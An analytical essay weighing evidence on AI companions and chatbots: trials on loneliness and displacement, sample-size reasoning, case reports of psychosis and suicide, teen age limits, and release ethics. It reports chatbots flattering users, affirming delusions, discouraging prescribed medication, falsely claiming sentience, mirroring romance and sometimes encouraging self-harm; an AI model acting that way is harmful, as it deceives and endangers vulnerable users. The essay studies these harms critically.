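De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly face to face before they began texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is serious because a new student who has met her texting partner may have gained a possible friend on campus, which could explain the result better than the texting does. Neither objection undermines the comparison between the chatbot and the journal, though the chatbot might have done better with a stronger memory.

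### Choosing what to compare with

Any estimate of an effect depends on what the comparison group was doing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a team from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the time of year could explain either change, as the researchers acknowledge.

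Their more worrying result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This finding is observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomly assigned which version people used but let them choose how long to talk. Average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for someone who had a terrible second week and talked more because of it.

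Even the differences between versions must be interpreted carefully. Voice users finished slightly less lonely than text users in an analysis that held talking time constant. But the assigned version affected talking time, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Holding it constant can therefore undo the balance that randomisation created. A text user who talks for six minutes may be keener on chatbots, or lonelier, than a voice user who does. Developers would be unwise to choose a product's voice on this evidence.

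*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that didn't use AI. The researchers assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and checked screenshots to confirm this. Both groups had a daily task on a screen, so any difference between them would be hard to attribute to the routine. Among the 155 people who finished, the researchers found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

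A null result like this can mean that there was no effect, or that the trial was too small to find one.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers compare the final scores of two equal groups. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The top of the formula works out at 15.68. To detect a difference of 0.1 SD, researchers therefore need 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. For 0.05 SD they need 15.68 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300. Halving the effect quadruples the sample. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers must recruit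 about 1,960 or 7,900 per group to end up with enough.

Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for each person's starting score, because much of the variation between people is there from the beginning. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjustment cuts the required number of participants by about half.

The formula implies that the Replika trial, which 155 people finished, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 SD but only about a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.1 SD. The result is decent evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but almost no evidence against a small one. The same caution applies to the UBC trial, which had about 100 students per group if the groups were equal.

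Small effects matter to a company with millions of users. If a product raised everyone's loneliness by 0.05 SD, and scores followed a bell curve, the share of people above the score that previously marked the loneliest 10% would rise to about 10.9%. Among ten million users, that is roughly 90,000 more people. Neither a user nor their doctor could notice a shift that small in the user's own loneliness.

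One trial has been large enough to look for effects this small. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365. People assigned to the conversations enjoyed them, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone.

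The economists registered their predictions in advance in an analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), which makes it harder to suspect them of fitting a story to the data afterwards. The plan explained how the conversations might help, by giving people support and structure for reflection, or hurt, by encouraging rumination or replacing company. It called for about 4,000 people per group at the end of the trial, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations (SD). In a trial of that size, an estimated difference of only about 0.04 SD is statistically significant, so significance alone is very little evidence of how large the harm was.

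The comparison also leaves the cause unclear. The control group had no daily task, so the harm might come from talking to a machine or simply from dwelling on personal concerns every day. Other results give the second explanation some support. Fang and colleagues found that people who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics fared slightly worse than those who discussed politics. Fréget told Fortune that a conversation with AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. A third group writing about the same concerns in a diary would have helped separate the two explanations.

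The French participants were also doing what researchers had asked, whereas Colin started talking about his mother because he wanted to. People who seek out these conversations might gain more from them than people who are assigned them, or might be more at risk.

De Freitas describes some contrary evidence from a six-week study, in which college students with a companion app built for wellness became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group again had no activity, so the benefit might come partly from taking part in a programme. But a product designed to support well-being could plausibly do better than whichever chatbots French adults had on their phones.

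### Less time with other people

The most common explanation for harm is displacement. If Colin spends an hour of his evening with the assistant, he can't spend that hour on the phone to his sister. He may also feel less need to ring her once he has told the assistant about his day. But using a chatbot might also lead him to talk to people more, because practising a difficult conversation with it might give him the confidence to have it.

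The French trial supports displacement, since people assigned to AI conversations ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time in person with friends and family. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block more than thirty services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely and reported 0.18 SD more in-person contact with others. The researchers found no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being.

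About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had begun asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues again. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken can lose a reason to call his mother, even if he never meant to replace her. If practical use displaces human contact in this way, a developer can't deal with the problem just by discouraging emotional conversations.

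The trial has several weaknesses:

- **Size.** The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the one they found for loneliness. Repeated surveys gave them some extra precision, but when a trial is small for the effect it is looking for, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too big.
- **Dropout.** About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. If contented people were the ones who left the one-day group, those who remained would look lonelier than the group really was, and giving up AI would seem to help more than it did. If lonely people left, the bias would run the other way. The researchers got similar results after weighting for dropout, but weighting can only correct for differences that they measured.
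- **Self-report.** Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to be good for them. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group said they were using AI much less than the one-day group did. Among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not statistically significant.
- **Selection.** Everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

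Researchers have to ask people about loneliness because it is a feeling. But asking about behavior, such as dinners and visits, introduces errors of memory and expectation that a phone's location data might avoid. Another reason for caution is that, in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to report that it had helped their relationships, but they scored no better on a separate measure of social health.

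Despite their weaknesses, the two experiments support each other. People spent more time alone when one team added AI conversations, and saw more of each other when the other team took AI away. The trials differed in population, country and type of use, and they don't share all the same weaknesses. It is now more likely than not that AI use displaces some human contact over a few weeks. The size of the effect is uncertain, and seeing fewer people for a month may do no lasting damage.

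### A year of use

No trial has assigned people to use an AI companion for a year or to go without one. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and their results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later reported being lonelier. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict any loss of connection.

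Each result could be right for its own measure. Emotional isolation can change from month to month, while a sense of connection is more stable, which leaves less change for chatbot use to predict. But testing several measures makes a chance association more likely, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

The second result is an example of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect comes first, as when Colin's loneliness led him to the assistant. Even a study that follows people over time can't rule out a cause that occurs between two surveys. If Colin's sister moved abroad in March, he might use the assistant more in April and feel lonelier in December, and his use would appear to predict his loneliness.

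Crédoc, a French research centre, found that people who use AI for emotional support, friendship or romance have busier social lives than average and still feel lonely. Adjusting for how many people someone sees would therefore miss much of what distinguishes these users from everyone else.

A company can also make its product look better or worse by choosing what to measure. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more people felt that their need for closeness and belonging was satisfied. General loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. A developer that asked only about closeness and belonging could use accurate figures to claim that its most attached customers were thriving.

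*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of people who use a companion app. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the app intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and those who were more engaged at the second survey had lower well-being. But after adjusting for later use and initial well-being, the researchers found no significant direct association between early use and later well-being.

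They then looked at contact with other people. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation (SD) more intensive reported 0.17 SD less in-person time with others, and each additional SD of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about 0.02 SD, less than half the effect that a trial would need 6,300 people per group to detect. The researchers could detect so small an association because it is the product of two larger ones. After accounting for in-person contact, they found no significant association between chatbot use and well-being.

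Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use and well-being. People who lost touch with their friends during the year might have felt worse and turned to Character.AI as a result.

Dropout is a bigger problem here than in any of the trials. Almost 63% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. The heaviest chatbot users were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being, so the final sample is presumably missing some heavy users who were doing well. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from differences they didn't observe.

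The product may have changed as well. The first surveys began in September 2024 and the last ended in May 2026, and the researchers couldn't see what Character.AI changed in between. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the safeguards OpenAI had at the time. If newer models lead to closer bonds, as Kirk and colleagues' ratings suggest, trials of older ones may understate both the comfort and the harm. Findings about time spent with a model are likely to last longer than findings about one voice or persona, which go out of date quickly, because people using a better model are still spending that time away from others.

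There is also less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. Folk and Dunn both worked on the UBC trial, and several of the researchers behind the deactivation experiment also ran the Character.AI study. Teams that share members often share measures and assumptions, so agreement between their studies is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between studies by unconnected teams.

### Grading the claims

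In the table below, high confidence means that another good study would be unlikely to overturn the claim. Moderate confidence means that the direction of the effect is probably right but its size may change. Low confidence means that one better study could easily reverse the claim.

| Claim about average effects | Confidence | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with an empathetic chatbot relieves loneliness for a short time | High | De Freitas and colleagues found relief against several comparisons, and more of it with a more empathetic bot |
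| With ordinary chatbots, daily relief does not build up into a lasting fall in loneliness | Moderate | The UBC trial and the week-long study agree; a companion built for wellness may do better |
| Asking adults to have daily personal conversations with AI makes them lonelier over four weeks | Moderate on direction, low on size and cause | Fréget and colleagues ran a very large trial with registered predictions, but the control group had no comparable task |
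| AI use replaces some contact with other people | Moderate | Adding AI and removing it gave matching results; participants reported their own contact |
| Lonely people turn to chatbots more | Moderate | Folk and Dunn found this over time with one of two measures, and it is plausible on other grounds |
| Longer daily use makes people lonelier | Low | In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants chose how long to talk; in the one by Zhao and colleagues, heavier daily users gained no more from stopping |
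| A year with an AI companion lowers well-being | Low | Zhang and colleagues found small indirect associations, no significant direct one, and heavy dropout |
| Five or more years of use with today's kind of chatbot helps or harms people | No basis for a grade | Nobody has used these systems for that long |

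## Estimating rare, severe harm and finding who is most at risk

A product can leave the average user better off while a few people suffer severe harm. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for a year and one of them becomes so isolated that his loneliness score rises by 3 standard deviations. That raises the group's average by 0.0003 SD, which is 1/200 of the effect that Fréget and colleagues designed their very large trial to detect. Researchers therefore have to count severe cases individually, and a count of zero can easily be mistaken for proof that there is no risk.

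### The rule of three

Suppose every participant in a trial has the same probability p of some harm, such as a psychotic episode. If there are n participants, the probability that all of them escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero cases is the one that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

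p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When a study finds no cases of a harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate, with about 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of participants. If none of 2,000 participants suffers the harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 people per million users. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, researchers would need 300,000 participants without a single case.

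A trial's ability to detect rare harm depends on how many people used the risky version. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, only about 400 people talked to the warmest version. Zero cases among 400 people would still be compatible with a rate as high as 0.75%. That limit applies only to people like the participants, and only for the length of the trial. A developer can't rely on a four-week trial that screens out anyone with a history of psychosis to show that a system is safe for people with that history, or for anyone in the third month of use.

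Most kinds of severe harm also happen to people who never use a chatbot. Suppose 3 adults in 10,000 develop psychosis for the first time each year, and a product doubles that rate. About 3,300 people would have to use the product for one more of them to become ill, a figure called the number needed to harm. Nobody is likely to run a trial that could detect the doubling, because it would need about 78,000 people per group for a full year, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

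A developer can still use the rule to work out how many disasters would be consistent with its evidence. It can then use individual cases, conversation records and counts of users in crisis to judge whether the real number is likely to be near the top of that range.

### Delusions

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who went to a London emergency department after a week of strange behaviour, having slept about five hours in six nights. The behaviour had begun after he took a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at an event. He believed his brain had been perfected, and he had been discussing this at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). "Your brain isn't fried," one reply read. "It's finally unboxed." The chatbot advised him to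 sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are more likely than the chatbot to have caused his illness. The chatbot seems more likely to have affected his treatment, because he cited its advice when he refused olanzapine in the emergency department. But he stopped taking olanzapine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time without the chatbot's advice. He says a different language model suggested seeing a doctor when he gave it the same prompt. One retest is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer can change how its system responds even when it can't know whether the response made anyone ill.

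Other cases are just as hard to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot from the previous three months. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a physical illness. Shah and Morrin mention an earlier patient, a medical professional with depression, who came to believe that she was in contact with a dead relative through ChatGPT. Her case closely resembles Colin's, but grief and depression can contribute to such beliefs without a chatbot.

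Danish psychiatrists searched the notes of about 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, most often through delusions. Clinicians hadn't routinely asked about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher, and the notes couldn't show how the patients would have done without chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, still says in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

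The most detailed evidence comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did, and used a language model to label 391,562 messages. The labels matched the researchers' own majority judgement about 78% of the time. By these labels, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. More than 70% of its messages were sycophantic. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

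This is good evidence about what happens during a delusional spiral, but Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they had no comparison group. If chatbots flatter everyone this much, flattery doesn't explain why these 19 people became deluded and millions of others did not. It is also unclear why conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic.

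Psychiatrists Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a person's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with the system's sycophancy and tendency to invent facts. This would explain why so few users are affected. For example, a man who suspects he has made a great discovery might tell the chatbot, which agrees and elaborates. He then returns with a bolder version, and talks less and less to the friends who might have laughed at it. The psychiatric review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence can generate hypotheses like this one but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

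Mania also makes people talkative and sleepless, and a chatbot is one of the few things they can talk to all night, so some heavy use must be a symptom. Still, the logs and transcripts show chatbots agreeing with delusions as they develop, which justifies moderate confidence that chatbots reinforce some delusions that have already begun. It is unknown whether they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

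### Suicidal users

Companies can count far more users in crisis than any clinic can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated rates for three groups. Shah and Morrin still relied on one of these rates in June 2026. The last column below applies the rates to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), assuming the rates hadn't changed.

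| Sign detected in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Different people may also be in crisis in different weeks, which would make the yearly total larger than the weekly one.

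OpenAI warns that its system has to tolerate false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. It would also miss the other 100, along with anyone who never told the chatbot about their plans.

The count shows that a general-purpose assistant regularly talks with people whose lives are at risk, so its developer can't treat such conversations as freak events. But even a perfect count couldn't establish cause, since some people are already suicidal when they turn to ChatGPT.

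Whether a chatbot contributed to an individual death can depend on what the person would have done without it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If she would otherwise have told one of them, the chatbot may have reduced her chance of rescue, even if every reply was kind. But it may have been her only outlet if she would otherwise have told nobody. We can't tell from her conversations which is true.

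But replies are sometimes plainly dangerous. Moore and colleagues manually checked 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the study's 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. These rates come from people who were already deluded, mostly using GPT-4o, so they don't describe ordinary users or current models. Even without a rate for the general population, developers know that their systems shouldn't encourage suicidal users to harm themselves.

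For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can check what they would have done otherwise, and a survey can't reach anyone who died. The same doubts apply to stories of harm, so it would be inconsistent to accept a family's account of a death as evidence while dismissing a survivor's account of being saved.

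There is stronger evidence that a chatbot can help people who are ill. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative AI therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list did. The chatbot was built for treatment, so the result doesn't carry over to companion apps, but developers can't assume vulnerable people are always safer without AI. The Danish notes also described 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for company or to understand their illness.

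### Severe dependence

The evidence on severe dependence is the weakest of the three, partly because researchers don't agree on where it begins. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Colin's nightly conversations wouldn't count by that standard, but they might if he began missing work after staying up to talk.

Clinicians have described signs of the condition. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and an increasingly narrow focus on the chatbot, and warns that these can come before a crisis. The man with mania told his doctors he had grown attached to the conversation because the computer could always reply, and had begun to ignore his family and friends.

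Hours of use are easier to measure than dependence, but they are a poor proxy for it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Two percent of ten million teenagers would be 200,000 people. Some of them might be revising for exams, while someone who relies on the chatbot for every difficult decision may use it for only ten minutes a day.

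### Who is most at risk

Psychiatrists worry most about people who are prone to psychosis or socially isolated, according to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases and expert commentary. The cases above suggest that lack of sleep, drug use and bereavement may also be risk factors. These are clinical judgements, and nobody has measured how much each factor raises the risk.

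Protecting the people at highest risk might not prevent most of the harm. Suppose 1% of a million users are highly vulnerable and one in 1,000 of them has a chatbot-related crisis each year, while the rate among everyone else is one in 20,000. The vulnerable group has 10 crises a year and everyone else has about 50, so a developer that excluded every vulnerable person would prevent only about a sixth of the crises. Epidemiologists see the same problem in heart disease, where many heart attacks happen to people at ordinary risk because there are so many of them. The man with mania had no psychiatric history, so a sign-up question about past illness wouldn't have identified him.

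Screening for vulnerability would also exclude some of the people with the most to gain. An isolated student who later says Replika kept her alive may look the same at sign-up as an isolated man who later stops talking to his friends. It is therefore safer to make the product suitable for vulnerable users than to try to keep them all out, and to exclude a group only when there is a strong separate reason to do so.

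### Minors and age limits

Developers most often exclude people by age. In October 2025, after the mother of a 14-year-old sued it over his death, Character.AI announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours a day and then end their open-ended chats. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) welcomes the decision but reports that young users filled forums with posts expressing grief, some about "losing the only 'person' who listens".

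Psychologists know a lot about adolescence but very little about how AI companions affect it. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) draws on Erik Erikson's theory that teenagers form an identity by trying out roles, relationships and values. Research on role-playing games and fan communities suggests that imaginary worlds can help with this, and that online spaces are especially useful to young people who lack support at home. A shy 15-year-old who practises asking someone out by talking to a fictional character could be doing something healthy.

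The fear is that teenagers will learn the wrong lessons about consent and give-and-take from an AI partner that is always available and never has needs of its own. This is an extrapolation from research on one-sided attachments to celebrities and fictional characters, and Bhat acknowledges that the effects on adolescent identity are poorly understood. Her survey of 344 Character.AI users found accounts of addictive use and of characters taking the place of people. The survey can show that some users have these experiences, but not that the app causes them or that they last into adulthood. The study of Chinese adolescents described earlier found that distress came before dependence, not after.

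Part of the case for age limits holds even without proof of harm. The best defence of leaving Colin alone is that adults can choose for themselves, which doesn't apply to a 13-year-old. If companions do interfere with a teenager's learning how to get on with other people, the loss may be hard to make up at 25. If that fear turns out to be wrong, a teenager who waited until 18 has missed a few years of a product she can then use for the rest of her life.

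That last point is much less persuasive for a teenager with nobody else to talk to, because someone in danger may not be able to wait a few years. Opponents also argue that a ban pushes young people to less careful companies or leads them to lie about their age. OpenAI defends teenagers' access to ChatGPT for learning and creativity, with stronger safeguards against romantic roleplay and content about self-harm. Teenagers now use general-purpose assistants for schoolwork, so a complete ban would take away that help as well as something to confide in.

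OpenAI put this alternative into practice in August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, rated it an unacceptable risk. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were warranted, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

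But one of the institute's own results is a problem for that proposal. Testers who registered as adults never got the teenage version, even after telling ChatGPT that they were 13. If a company can't recognise a 13-year-old who gives her age, it can't reliably exclude her. Stricter checks, such as identity documents, would catch more children but would require every adult to give up some privacy.

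Whether an age limit is justified depends on the product. An under-18 limit on open-ended AI companions is reasonable now, because the relationship is the main thing a companion offers and children can't consent to the risk as adults can. The same limit on general-purpose assistants would take much more away from young people, so developers have better reason to restrict romance and simulated affection in those products than to restrict access. Under either policy, developers still have a duty to help teenagers who are already attached, since a sudden ban may hurt them most.

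### Grave harm to a few and mild benefit to many

Suppose a companion app gives ten million people a slightly better evening and contributes to 20 deaths a year. If we add up benefits and harms, enough good evenings will outweigh the deaths. T. M. Scanlon argues against this kind of adding in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

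Yet we often accept trades of this sort. Alastair Norcross pointed out in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that a lower speed limit would save lives, but that most people still think it permissible to keep a higher one for convenience. A common answer is that drivers face a risk, whereas Jones is certain to suffer. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should ask whether each person could reasonably accept their own prospects in advance. Each of us may reasonably accept a tiny chance of disaster in exchange for a nearly certain benefit, as with a vaccine that has a very rare but serious side effect.

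A developer could use this argument to defend its app, but only if the risk is spread fairly evenly. Someone with bipolar disorder may face a risk many times higher than average for the same pleasant evening, and the fact that the gamble is good for other people doesn't justify it to him. The more a developer learns about who is at risk, the less it can rely on the average user's prospects. That doesn't excuse developers from finding out, since Lange's duty of care requires them to look for harm. His account doesn't settle whether benefits to some users can justify risks to others, though, because it concerns what a developer owes each user separately and leaves conflicts between users for later work.

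The benefits aren't all mild either. If Replika really did stop some of those 30 students from attempting suicide, there may be lives saved as well as lives lost. Even people who agree with Scanlon that many small benefits can't outweigh one grave harm usually think that saving more lives matters. Unfortunately, we don't know how many lives are saved or how many are lost.

Much of the harm may also be avoidable without losing the benefits, in which case the two need not be weighed against each other. A chatbot can comfort lonely people without telling anyone that his brain is "unboxed" or encouraging anyone's suicide. Mild benefits to many users can at most excuse the harm that remains after a developer has taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and only if those harmed are adults who knew about the risk and could reasonably accept it.

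## Deciding on release while long-term effects are unknown

Suppose a company builds an AI companion with a warmer voice and a better memory than anything its rivals sell. Its longest trial lasted four weeks, and nobody knows what five years of use would do to people. The company could release the companion to everyone and fix whatever proves harmful, or hold it back until there is good evidence that it is safe. It could also release it to a limited number of people, under terms like those of a medical experiment, and expand access only if they do well. Delaying the decision has the same effect as holding the companion back.

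### Three policies

Companies release most consumer technology without proving that it is safe. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) contrasts the iPhone with a cancer drug. Apple could start selling the iPhone even though nobody knew what near-universal smartphone use would do to society, whereas a drug company would have needed a decade of trials. The case for treating an AI companion like a phone is that lonely people get help sooner and that a company can fix software overnight once users reveal a problem.

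OpenAI made such a repair when it undid the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. But before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. None of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, so it relied on the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

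The repair was quick because flattery is noticeable in a single conversation. If the update had instead made people slightly less likely to call their family, the harm would not have been noticeable within days. A company also has to look for such harm to find it. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024, almost two years after launching it.

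OpenAI has also held a product back. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would allow sexually explicit conversations. The Next Web (2026) reported that by March 2026 the company had postponed it indefinitely and wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment first. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts adult mode as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that OpenAI's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and that the company's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI has 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate could let in as many as 12 million of them. This was a good reason to wait, regardless of what the research on attachment might find.

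Adults who wanted the mode could still use the rest of ChatGPT, so they lost fairly little by waiting. Isolated people lose more when a company holds back an entire companion. Demanding proof of long-term safety is also impractical, because nobody can observe five years of use before a product is released. Simulations and studies of similar products can help, but a company that applied the demand strictly would never release anything new.

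Under the third policy, the company openly treats the release as an experiment. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing a technology with little operating experience is already an experiment on society, so its makers should run it responsibly. This approach is slower than a full launch and still exposes some people to unknown harm. A company could also abuse the policy by calling an ordinary launch an experiment and learning nothing from it.

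### What precaution can and can't settle

People who want to hold products back often appeal to the precautionary principle, the view that protective measures against serious harm shouldn't wait for proof. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, applies roughly this principle to environmental damage, but only for cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

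The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong version of the principle forbids every option. Applied to the new companion, the objection runs as follows:

1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, even if nobody has proved the danger.
2. Releasing the companion might contribute to some suicides.
3. Holding it back might do so too, since some students say that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide.
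4. A limited release carries both risks on a smaller scale.
5. So the principle forbids full release, limited release and no release.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and news outlets are more likely to report a death after months of chatbot use than an ordinary lonely evening. People also dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to assume that nature is benign. The equivalent assumption here would be that human company is always good for people, even though some people have violent partners.

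Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Asbestos is a standard example, because regulators waited for proof of harm and acted too late to prevent much of it. The reply is less convincing for AI companions, because a lonely person who gives one up may have nobody else to talk to, whereas builders could replace asbestos with another material.

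The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the objection in 2006 by confining precaution to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic threats.

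In such cases, Gardiner recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A full release of the companion arguably fails only the second condition, because an isolated adult might gain a great deal from it. A single feature can meet all four. If the companion pleaded with distressed users not to log off, the company could remove the pleading and those users would lose almost nothing. Gardiner's principle is therefore more useful for judging features than whole products.

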